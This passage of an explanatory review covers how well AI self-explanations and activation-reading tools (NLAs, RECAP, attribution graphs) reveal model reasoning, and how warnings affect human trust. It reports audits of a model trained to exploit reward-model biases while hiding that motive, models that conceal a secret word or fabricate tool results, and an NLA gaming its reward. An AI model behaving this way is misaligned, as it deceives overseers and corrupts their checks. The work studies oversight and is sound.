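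Private codes seem to be a smaller problem in the NLAs Anthropic has released. Paraphrasing the Qwen NLA's explanations lowered its score only a little, and the drop should have been larger if the score depended on exact wording. Denamganaï also found that a reconstructor could work from plain English written by an outside model almost as well as from its own verbalizer's explanations. Neither result rules out codes in individual claims, and longer training could make codes more common.

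Dingeto tried to make the Qwen NLA's claims more reliable by rewarding the verbalizer for grounding. The reward rose, but the separate audit found no increase in grounded claims. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Selecting the most truthful of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

### Training a model to be easier to read

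Since changing the NLA didn't work, Dingeto changed the model it reads. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds small linear predictors during the model's own training. They try to read a chosen set of facts from its activations, and the model learns to make those facts readable while it learns to predict text:

total loss = next-token loss + w × predictors' loss

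Here w is the weight given to the predictors. The chosen facts come from the training text, so the model can't do well by matching a mistaken explanation of itself. Dingeto then measures success with new probes not used in training.

In the toy stories, new probes could read all of the chosen facts that had appeared before the activation. Explanations from new NLAs included those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. But the explanations still contained claims about what came later. Of 800 such claims, 706 were false. The probes correctly gave no verdict on any of them, because an activation can't be used to confirm or refute something it doesn't contain.

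Dingeto next continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model, using RECAP with 64 chosen words. An NLA had to name which of these words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. Dingeto could list those words exactly, so the experiment measured both soundness and completeness.

| Model and NLA training | Word claims made | Claims that were true | Listed words named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without RECAP, standard | 406 | 6% | 7% |
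| Without RECAP, stronger | 92 | 15% | 4% |
| With RECAP, standard | 252 | 44% | 29% |
| With RECAP, stronger | 312 | 57% | 47% |

RECAP greatly improved both soundness and completeness. In the two rows without it, soundness rose with stronger training while completeness fell. The NLA made far fewer claims, so a larger share of them was true even though it named fewer of the words. A reader who checked only its claims would have thought its explanations had improved.

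Even the best NLA in the table left out more than half of the words. New probes read the RECAP model's activations much more reliably than the NLA described them. Given one word from the passage and one that wasn't in it, the probes scored the right word higher at least 97% of the time, compared with 77–80% without RECAP. Dingeto tried a larger reconstructor, a direct reward for truth and several other changes, but none closed the gap between what a probe could read and what the NLA wrote.

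The model predicted the next token less well when it had to keep more facts readable. With 64 words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats, or about 13–18% less probability.

The new probes can also catch false claims. Dingeto simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in an explanation with the false word that lowers the reconstruction score least. That word lowered the score about 87% less than a random false word would, so the score was almost no help in detecting the change. The probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% of the time without it. RECAP gave the probe no advantage on words that Dingeto hadn't chosen in advance.

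That restriction matters for oversight, because developers would have to know what they wanted to monitor before they gave the model this training. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, though using them on every tenth step preserved most of it. Pythia-160M is much smaller than current models, most of the results come from a single run, and nobody has tried RECAP on open-ended claims such as a model's reasons for an answer. RECAP also shows only that a fact is present. When Dingeto altered the activations, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a fact could be easy to read but have no influence on the answer.

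### Rewarding accurate claims

RECAP requires further training of the model. Developers who want to leave the model unchanged can instead train its NLA to make fewer false claims, as Bazzani and Mossing did for Qwen3-8B. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they continued for 50 more with an extra reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 provided the accuracy scores, judging each explanation against the source text and four possible continuations. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations, but its other results didn't get meaningfully worse.

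The researchers had first tried applying the reward throughout training. That also reduced false claims, apparently by making the explanations vaguer. One source text described a Korean-language event and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout described it as probably at a university. The second answer is more accurate, but neither mentions Cornell.

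The scoring rules explain part of the risk. The judge scored a short accurate explanation higher than a detailed one with errors, although it gave little credit for statements too vague to be useful. It ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. An NLA can therefore get a higher accuracy score without becoming more reliable about motives and plans, which are what an auditor most wants to know. Readers who see the improved score might still put more trust in what it says about them.

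### Testing for content that researchers know is there

To find out whether explanations include what matters, Bazzani and Mossing built tests around facts they could establish independently.

| Test | How the researchers know the answer | What the explanation should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Each of 20 models has learned to hide a particular word | The word, within three guesses by a judge |
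| Latent knowledge | Records give a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's first language | The correct group |
| Hint influence | They ask the question again without a misleading hint | Whether the hint caused the wrong answer |
| Fabrication | A broken tool makes the task impossible, but the model reports a result | That the model made the result up |

The latent-knowledge test shows that an NLA can recover something a model doesn't report. Across 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B usually identified the tested attributes better from NLA explanations than from the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the same test would reveal little about a model that capable.

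The researchers also combined the brief accuracy training with other changes. The improved NLA received activations from many layers and a summary of earlier positions. It did better than the ordinary NLA on most tests, but it was no better at detecting the influence of a hint or the age of a blogger. Results on fabrication varied too much between training runs to compare the two NLAs.

Every score rose in the first 100 rounds of training, but longer training didn't reliably help. The NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts, while their scores for hints and bloggers' ages stopped improving. The NLAs got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though their reconstructions continued to improve.

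Bazzani and Mossing suggest three possible reasons why useful information might not appear. The activation may not contain it, including it may not increase the reconstruction reward, or the NLA may not yet have learned to express it. They think the first could apply to hints, since knowing whether a hint changed an answer requires knowing what the model would have done without it. The second could apply to the scores that fell, because the NLA may have replaced useful information with text that helped the reconstructor more. In that case, an auditor who chose the NLA with the best reconstruction score could get less of the information they needed.

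### Completeness needs a separate list

Checking an explanation's claims measures its soundness, but measuring its completeness requires a list, from another source, of what it should have included.

Suppose an NLA explanation of the bakery's refusal contains eight claims. Four describe facts that influenced the decision, and four are invented, such as the owner's training in Lyon. A perfect checker would remove the invented claims, raising soundness from 50% to 100%. But completeness would stay at 40%, because the explanation would give only four of the ten facts that influenced the decision. The checker would give the same report if the decision had depended on a hundred facts.

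The officer's confidence could therefore rise or fall. Seeing half of the claims fail might make the officer more cautious about the whole explanation. But a clean copy with the message "4 of 4 claims confirmed" might lead the officer to think that the bank had verified the model's reasoning, when it had verified only four statements about it.

Researchers can get a list by planting the facts themselves, as they do in hint experiments. The model with the hidden motive is an unusually detailed example. Its creators wrote a fictional research paper that described 52 biases in the systems used to score AI answers, then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. Auditors could therefore look for both the motive behind the behaviour and the individual biases. An AI auditor with access to an NLA was more likely to find the motive, but didn't find significantly more biases. If the auditor had reported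 the motive and five of the 47 biases, a check of its claims would have found no errors, and only the original list would have shown that it missed the other 42.

Tests with planted facts may be too easy, because a model that has learned to hide one word may represent that word more strongly than an ordinary model represents its reasons. The results also apply only to the kind of fact that researchers planted. If the bank adds a known influence to 20 test applications and the explanations mention it in eight, it has measured 40% completeness for that influence. Other influences could be much easier or harder to put into words.

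For a real refusal, nobody has a full list of what influenced the model. The bank could list every fact in the application, but many of them may not have affected the answer, and the model may have relied on associations that the application never mentions. The bank could also plant the influences that worry it most, such as the owner's postcode, and check how often they appear in the explanations, but this would miss any influence that nobody at the bank thought to plant.

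## Which tests against the model show how much has been understood?

A bank that can't list every factor behind a refused application can still test an explanation against the model. The most direct test of understanding is whether a reader can predict what the model will do. Three other, narrower kinds of test check whether a stated factor can change the output, whether a finding is more than an artefact of one method, and whether an explanation helps an investigator find a planted problem. An incomplete explanation can pass all of these tests.

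### Predicting altered cases

An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions. A prediction score means little without a baseline. In the bakery example, the model refused the original application but approved nine of the ten altered versions. The loan officer scored 50% after reading the explanation, but a colleague who predicted approval every time without reading it would have scored 90%. Readers can also score well without relying on the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that people may predict from their knowledge of the world instead.

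Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 percentage points. The normalised gain is 25%, because the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors.

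Researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from datasets on health, business and ethics, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two details. Each model answered and explained the first case, and five predictor models predicted its answer to the second. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested, with gains of about 4 to 11 points and normalised gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contain some information about the model that other models couldn't supply.

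Even so, most of the prediction errors remained, and 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal and it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the explanation had left out whatever changed its choice.

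People may gain more confidence than accuracy from a model's explanations of its own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence could have come from seeing each question twice, and GPT-4 is an old model. Still, this is unusually direct evidence of over-trust, because the same people rated their confidence and made predictions that the researchers could check.

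### Can translated activations improve predictions?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder test, using odd behaviours that arose mostly in real conversations instead of hints that researchers had planted. In one case, the parameter names "max" and "min" led Gemma-3-27B to misdescribe the range of a random-number function. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

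Each predictor received the original conversation and a proposed edit like this one, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an NLA, an Activation Oracle or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks an activation into features that each correspond roughly to one concept. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an edit that had this effect than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

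| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With Activation Oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved predictions, and Gemini did much worse with two of them. Changing how many activations the predictor could read made no difference. The NLA's explanations usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

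When an explanation didn't mention something, the predictors often took that as evidence that it didn't matter. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, because it more often predicted no effect. In an example from an earlier run, Gemma turned a tabloid headline about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about charity. Changing "crew" to "fans" produced a story without the charity. The NLA's explanation at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the word didn't matter.

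The same inference worked in another case. Gemma had recommended a chatbot model that can't generate text, and none of the NLA explanations mentioned that limitation. The predictor correctly concluded from this that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language wouldn't change its recommendation. A reader who had only the explanations couldn't have told in which case the omission was a reliable basis for a prediction.

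It isn't clear whether better tools would help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain the causal link, in which case researchers would have to study the model's weights or circuits. Alternatively, the link may be there but current tools don't reveal it. The first possibility would explain why Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA got no better at detecting a hint's influence.

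A reader who passes a prediction test can anticipate the model's response to the kinds of change tested. But the explanation may still omit an influence that the test didn't vary, and the reader may be using a different rule that happens to give the same answers in the cases tested. Someone who thought the Catalan program tripled the last number and subtracted one would correctly predict 5 and 14, but would then predict 41 instead of 42.

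Accurate prediction also doesn't require access to the model's internal state. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour well, but no better than the other model did after training on the same data. Both had apparently learned patterns that an outsider could also learn from the behaviour. This seems to conflict with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations, although their experiment tested written reasons rather than yes-or-no predictions.

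### Editing an explanation to change the output

Unlike prediction, which tests the reader, an intervention tests the explanation itself. Researchers change something the explanation states and check whether the model's output changes accordingly. They have done this with the J-lens by swapping one concept for another, and they can do it with an NLA by editing the text. If they only alter a single claim and see how the rebuilt activation changes, they have done half the test, because they haven't checked the model's output.

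Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed these steps to change Claude Opus 4.6's planned rhyme.

1. They took the NLA explanation of the activation at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it".
2. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
3. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited text into activations. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction, Δ.
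4. They pushed the model's real activation in that direction and let the model write the next line.

If h is the real activation and vertical bars denote length, the formula is

new activation = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

Suppose h is (3, 4), with length 5, and the edit changes the rebuilt activation from (2, 1) to (2, 3). The push then points straight up the second axis. With α = 0.5, its length is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the new activation is (3, 6.5). Using the difference between two rebuilt activations cancels any errors they share. But the researchers choose α, so the size of the push doesn't show how strongly the model had relied on its original plan.

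With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change the rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An edit can therefore fail because the researchers intervened in the wrong place, even if the explanation was true.

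A successful edit can also mislead. The new text contained the word "mouse", so the push might have made that word more likely without changing a plan. The "reward" to "penalty" edit avoids this problem. There, the user wanted an odd number but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers averaged the direction from the edit over five explanations and applied it at the last character of the formula's closing tag. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't include any particular number to write.

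A random edit of the same kind had less effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. The edit may still have either led Opus to treat even numbers as penalised or only weakened the information about the reward. Opus always gave odd numbers when the system prompt was absent, so either explanation fits the result. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

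### Why a successful edit doesn't rule out other causes

Both edits suggest that the explanation contained something that could affect the output, but neither shows that it contained everything that affected it. In the bakery example, changing any one of nine facts would reverse the refusal. An explanation that mentioned only the rent would pass an intervention test on the rent, even though it left out the other eight facts.

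*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. When the input is 1, switching off either component changes nothing, because the other still produces the output. An account that names only A therefore matches every output, and so does one that names only B. Preferring the simpler account doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

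When the input is 0, switching on A changes the output to 1. This proves that A can affect the output, but researchers learn nothing about B from it. They can find both routes by intervening on each component separately, but someone who tests only what the explanation mentions would never test B. An edit with no effect also doesn't prove that a factor is irrelevant, because another route may compensate.

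### Checking one method against another

Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although its rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, then relied on that answer instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each of a model's features contributed to an output by calculating how the output would respond to small changes in those features.

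The graph supported the explanation. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem, before the model had called the tool. When it wrote its reply, the model drew on both its own answer and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. This is good evidence of where the number came from, because the graph doesn't depend on the NLA's wording. The graph doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the conflict. The system prompt had described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, which may be part of the reason.

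Corroboration can show that an explanation is right even if nobody needed it to guess the cause. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour, with no access to the activations, and asked for five possible causes. For one NLA case study, the first guess in all 20 attempts was the reported cause, that the model had relied on its own arithmetic. For the other three, the reported cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have included clues. Even so, the results suggest that the harder problem is often choosing between plausible causes, which the prediction test measures.

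### Would a random network give the same result?

Two methods can also agree because both produce plausible results whatever they examine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. According to the paper, several methods of explaining neural networks, including probes and SAEs, can similarly find plausible patterns in untrained networks with random weights.

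The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, and k of them score at least as well as the real network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies match or beat the real network, p is 4/101, or about 4%. A small p means that a random network would rarely do as well. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, but only if none of them does as well as the real network.

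Comparing a model with randomised copies of itself can change the conclusion. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. Much of the information was already in the numbers that represent the input words, and it was still there after random layers had processed them. The probes had found real information, but it would have been a mistake to credit the model's training with producing it.

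Researchers can use other controls to answer different questions. They can randomise a single block of the network, rotate its activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version. The paper also recommends repeating the analysis with different data and settings. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them, which would at least warn readers that their preferred explanation isn't the only candidate.

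Denamganaï applies a similar idea to NLAs, running tests with explanations from the wrong conversation. Passing such a control rules out one way of being fooled, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information or that the explanation includes everything else that mattered.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

An end-to-end audit tests whether explanations help someone reach a correct conclusion about a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents the model with the hidden motive, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its odd habits ranged from adding chocolate to recipes to avoiding advice to see a doctor. An agent won if its report went beyond listing these habits and established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in its scoring system.

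The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it lacked knowledge of the original experiment. They could question the model under study and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. In a typical successful run, an agent prompted one of the odd habits, read the NLA's explanations of the response, and found that they described the habit as a known bias of the scoring system.

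Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The relative improvement is large, but agents with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of audits. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one win about 75% of the time. But in a real audit, nobody would know which of the ten reports were right.

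How much the NLA helped depended on what else the agents had. NLAs also raised the win rate when agents could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the pretraining data (the general text from the first stage of training), search alone worked well and an NLA added nothing. That data contained the fictional paper describing the biases, and agents often found it almost immediately by searching for "reward model", the technical name for the scoring system. They did worse with all the data because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

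The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, so a win shows that an agent has identified the main cause but doesn't show how much of the resulting behaviour it has missed.

The NLA's own training data didn't include the fictional paper, but the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned about the paper. Some of the verbalizer's text might therefore have come from this inherited knowledge instead of the activation. Such text would still help auditors looking for a hidden motive, but it wouldn't be a sound explanation of the activation.

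Success on this model may not carry over to ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training can leave concepts in a model's activations that are unrelated to the conversation. If the explanation mentions scoring biases while the model is writing an omelette recipe, the auditor has an obvious lead. An ordinary model's mistakes are often caused by something already in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", and nothing in the explanation looks out of place.

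## Does telling readers what is missing help?

Deliberately partial explanations can reduce over-trust, which seems to contradict much of the evidence about omissions. In 2025, Sander de Jong and three colleagues tested such explanations in two experiments, with 264 and 210 people. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, people who saw part of the AI's solution relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. People who saw the complete solution did better still, so the benefit seems to have come from what the explanation included, not from what it left out.

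The partial explanations were a form of cognitive forcing, an interface design that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Someone who gets half a solution can presumably see where it stops, finish it, and compare the result with the AI's answer. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) reports that people did this only when they felt able to reason on their own, and otherwise relied on the AI.

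Other experiments suggest that readers need to be able to check the answer. Across five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three kinds of cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. In a 373-person study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations.

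Readers can rarely fill the gaps in an explanation of a model's reasoning by thinking harder. In the bakery example, the loan officer might catch a wrong refusal by working out whether the bakery deserves a loan, but couldn't tell from the four stated facts that the model also relied on six others. Cognitive forcing could therefore correct the officer's trust in the answer without improving their understanding of the model.

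### Lower trust or better-matched trust?

A warning can reduce over-trust just by making people reject more answers, including correct ones. To find out whether it does more than that, researchers need to compare two rates:

gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose the bank's model gets 80 of 100 loan decisions right, and the officer accepts 90% of the right decisions and 90% of the wrong ones. The bank then tries two warnings, one shown on every decision and the other mostly on doubtful ones.

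| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 points |
| Same warning every time | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 points |
| Warning on doubtful decisions | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 50 points |

The first warning stops four wrong decisions but makes the officer reject 16 additional correct ones. The officer trusts the model less but is no better at telling when it is wrong.

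Expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning can have the same effect. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions each, along with a language model's answers and step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning ended with a confident sentence, a doubtful one (such as "I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question") or neither.

| Wording | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Answers accepted | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) |
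|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.14 | 96% | 5.96 |
| Neither | 3.97 | 91% | 5.59 |
| Doubtful | 3.75 | 84% | 5.31 |

The sentence expressing doubt couldn't help people identify bad reasoning, because the researchers attached it to correct and incorrect reasoning equally often. It may even have made their decisions worse. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning placed Miami in California, but both the flawed and the correct reasoning came with the right answer, no. If the other questions followed this pattern, people put off by the doubt were rejecting correct answers.

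People accepted fewer answers when the reasoning contained a mistake (86%, compared with 94%), so they were reading it with some care. Some also used it to look for omissions. One participant wrote, "It shows me if the answer it provided is hiding any context." This is risky because, as the hint experiments show, a chain of thought can omit the hint that decided the answer. Delaying the reasoning or hiding it behind a button made no significant difference.

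Wording that reflects the model's actual uncertainty should do better, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. Some people saw an estimate of the model's uncertainty for either the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

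| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

No display made the gap reliably larger or smaller. Marking uncertain words made people accept more answers of both kinds. Marking uncertain steps lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5, but they were no more accurate. They also searched the web less, on 24.7% of questions compared with 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Relying on the display would be a problem if its uncertainty estimates were wrong, and models are often overconfident.

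*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern when it tested four ways of presenting AI advice drawn from several kinds of data. Between the first and the fourth, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they followed also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%, so the gap between the two barely changed. Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy, but people still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

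### Correcting a particular misreading

A more successful approach is to tell readers which conclusion an explanation doesn't support, just as they are about to draw it. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. They showed the participants three explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit: a ranking of the inputs by importance, a counterfactual, and a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one input varied and the others stayed fixed.

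When an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, people rarely said so. All nine used the shape of the curves to judge which input had mattered most, although the curves don't show this. Four assumed that if an input had lowered the score, the applicant should increase that input. Seven thought the inputs in the counterfactual must be the most important.

Giving people more explanations didn't reliably correct these mistakes. When the researchers showed all three explanations side by side, one person misread the curves and took the ranking's apparent agreement as confirmation. Many misreadings also persisted when a chatbot supplied the right explanation, because it didn't tell people why the first one couldn't answer their question. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that supplying missing information may not correct what readers have already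 assumed about it.

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that addresses the mistaken assumption first. It has four steps.

1. Work out what the user wants to know.
2. Compare the question with a written record of what the current explanation shows, how it is made and what it can't support.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, tell the user why.
4. Show another explanation that can answer it.

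For example, if someone looking at the curves asks which input mattered most, the chatbot explains that a curve shows how the score would change if that input changed, not how much the input contributed to the current score. It then shows the importance ranking.

The researchers tested this online with 316 people. Each person saw either the importance ranking or the curves, and had no chatbot, a chatbot that stopped after step 3, or the full Navigator. People with a chatbot practised on two applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The right answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

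| Questions | No chatbot | Told about limits only | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, answerable | 67.6% correct | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Ranking, unanswerable | 28.7% correct | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable | 16.4% correct | 34.3% | 60.6% |

This is better evidence than a fall in trust. If people had only learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on the answerable questions. With the full Navigator, they did better on those questions too, by 12.8 percentage points for the ranking and 13.4 for the curves.

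Some of the improvement may have come from practice. People with a chatbot took about 16 minutes and those without one took 10, and the large study had no group that spent the extra time with an ordinary chatbot. Time can't explain the advantage of the full Navigator over the version that stopped at step 3, because those groups took almost the same time. The final questions covered the same kinds of misreading that the researchers had found in the interviews and written into the chatbot's records, so the chatbot might help less with a mistake that nobody had anticipated.

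The published totals are also inconsistent with the ranking scores. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, those scores imply an overall accuracy of 44.3% without a chatbot and 71.6% with the full Navigator, but the paper reports 49.3% and 76.0%. The improvement is about 27 points either way.

People's own impressions were a less useful guide. People who were told only about the limits rated the ranking as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. Those who were also given another explanation rated the ranking as more detailed than those told only about the limits, although it was no more detailed. Filling one gap may make the original explanation feel more complete than it is.

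Credit-scoring charts are a much easier case than a chain of thought, which has no fixed scope to record. A developer could still list conclusions that the chain doesn't support, such as "the postcode isn't mentioned, so it had no effect". Step 4 is harder, because often no other explanation would show whether the postcode mattered. So the results for people told only about the limits are probably a better guide to what this approach could achieve. Those people still got at least half of the unanswerable questions wrong.

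### What to show beside an explanation

A company that publishes explanations of a model's reasoning could also describe their limits or ask readers to test themselves. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from other settings.

| Measure | Status | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| State which layers, positions or steps someone examined | Only proposed for language-model reasoning; a related method tested on charts | About six extra minutes in the chart study; effect on trust in correct answers unknown |
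| Report how much is missing | Tested elsewhere, on answers drawn from research papers | About 90 seconds' wait per question and a more cluttered screen |
| Ask readers to explain or predict before rating their understanding | Tested elsewhere, on charts | About 7 to 11 minutes to write an explanation; may lower confidence in general |

A statement of scope needs to make clear what readers can't conclude. The loan officer wouldn't understand "Layer 40, position 212", but "This explanation covers one moment in the model's processing, so a fact it doesn't mention may still have affected the decision" would at least warn against a specific mistake. Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limitation at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones mattered to their question. AI judges may need more than this, since explaining the rule about incomplete sources only partly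 helped the models that Min and colleagues tested.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that is a close parallel to reporting how much is missing from an explanation. The interface compares a language model's answer with the research papers it draws on. It lists relevant claims that the answer leaves out under "Claims omitted from answer", and a bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer includes. Twenty-six researchers used the interface to edit AI-written text and did a similar task with ordinary source citations.

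Participants trusted the model less when they could see the omissions, but they didn't edit its text more heavily or report a different level of confidence in their final versions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the AI to avoid demanding work. A drop in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that a warning about omissions protects anyone from a bad answer.

The interface could calculate a share because the papers provided a separate list of relevant claims. A model's reasoning comes with no such list, so a count like "3 of 7 removed" covers only what the model wrote. The bank might do better to report the result of a test with a planted influence, such as "When the postcode changed the decision, the explanation mentioned it in 8 of 20 cases." That would give the officer a reason not to assume the postcode had no effect when an explanation leaves it out.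 None of these experiments tested how readers respond to such a figure.

Asking readers to predict the model's answers tests their understanding directly. They also need to see their results, because taking the test alone didn't lower people's ratings of their own understanding in the study by Chromik and colleagues. The bank would therefore need to prepare altered applications, run them through the model and show officers which predictions were wrong. Asking officers only to explain the decision would take less work, but any drop in confidence afterwards might be partly a general loss of confidence, as Meyers and colleagues found.

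The wording of a prompt can matter as well. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on people who were reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. People missed errors least often with a prompt about assumptions and most often with a "what if" prompt. That was the only reliable difference in missed errors, so neither prompt clearly did better than no prompt. People given the assumptions prompt also doubted error-free work least often, which suggests that people can read more carefully without rejecting more good answers.

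Each of these measures takes time, and people may stop paying attention to them. De Jong warns that workers who see the same prompts repeatedly may learn to respond without thinking, and that most of the evidence comes from single sessions. An organisation that judges its staff by speed may also resist a tool that slows them down. To save time and help officers stay attentive, the bank could ask them for predictions on only a random sample of applications and change which facts it alters each time.
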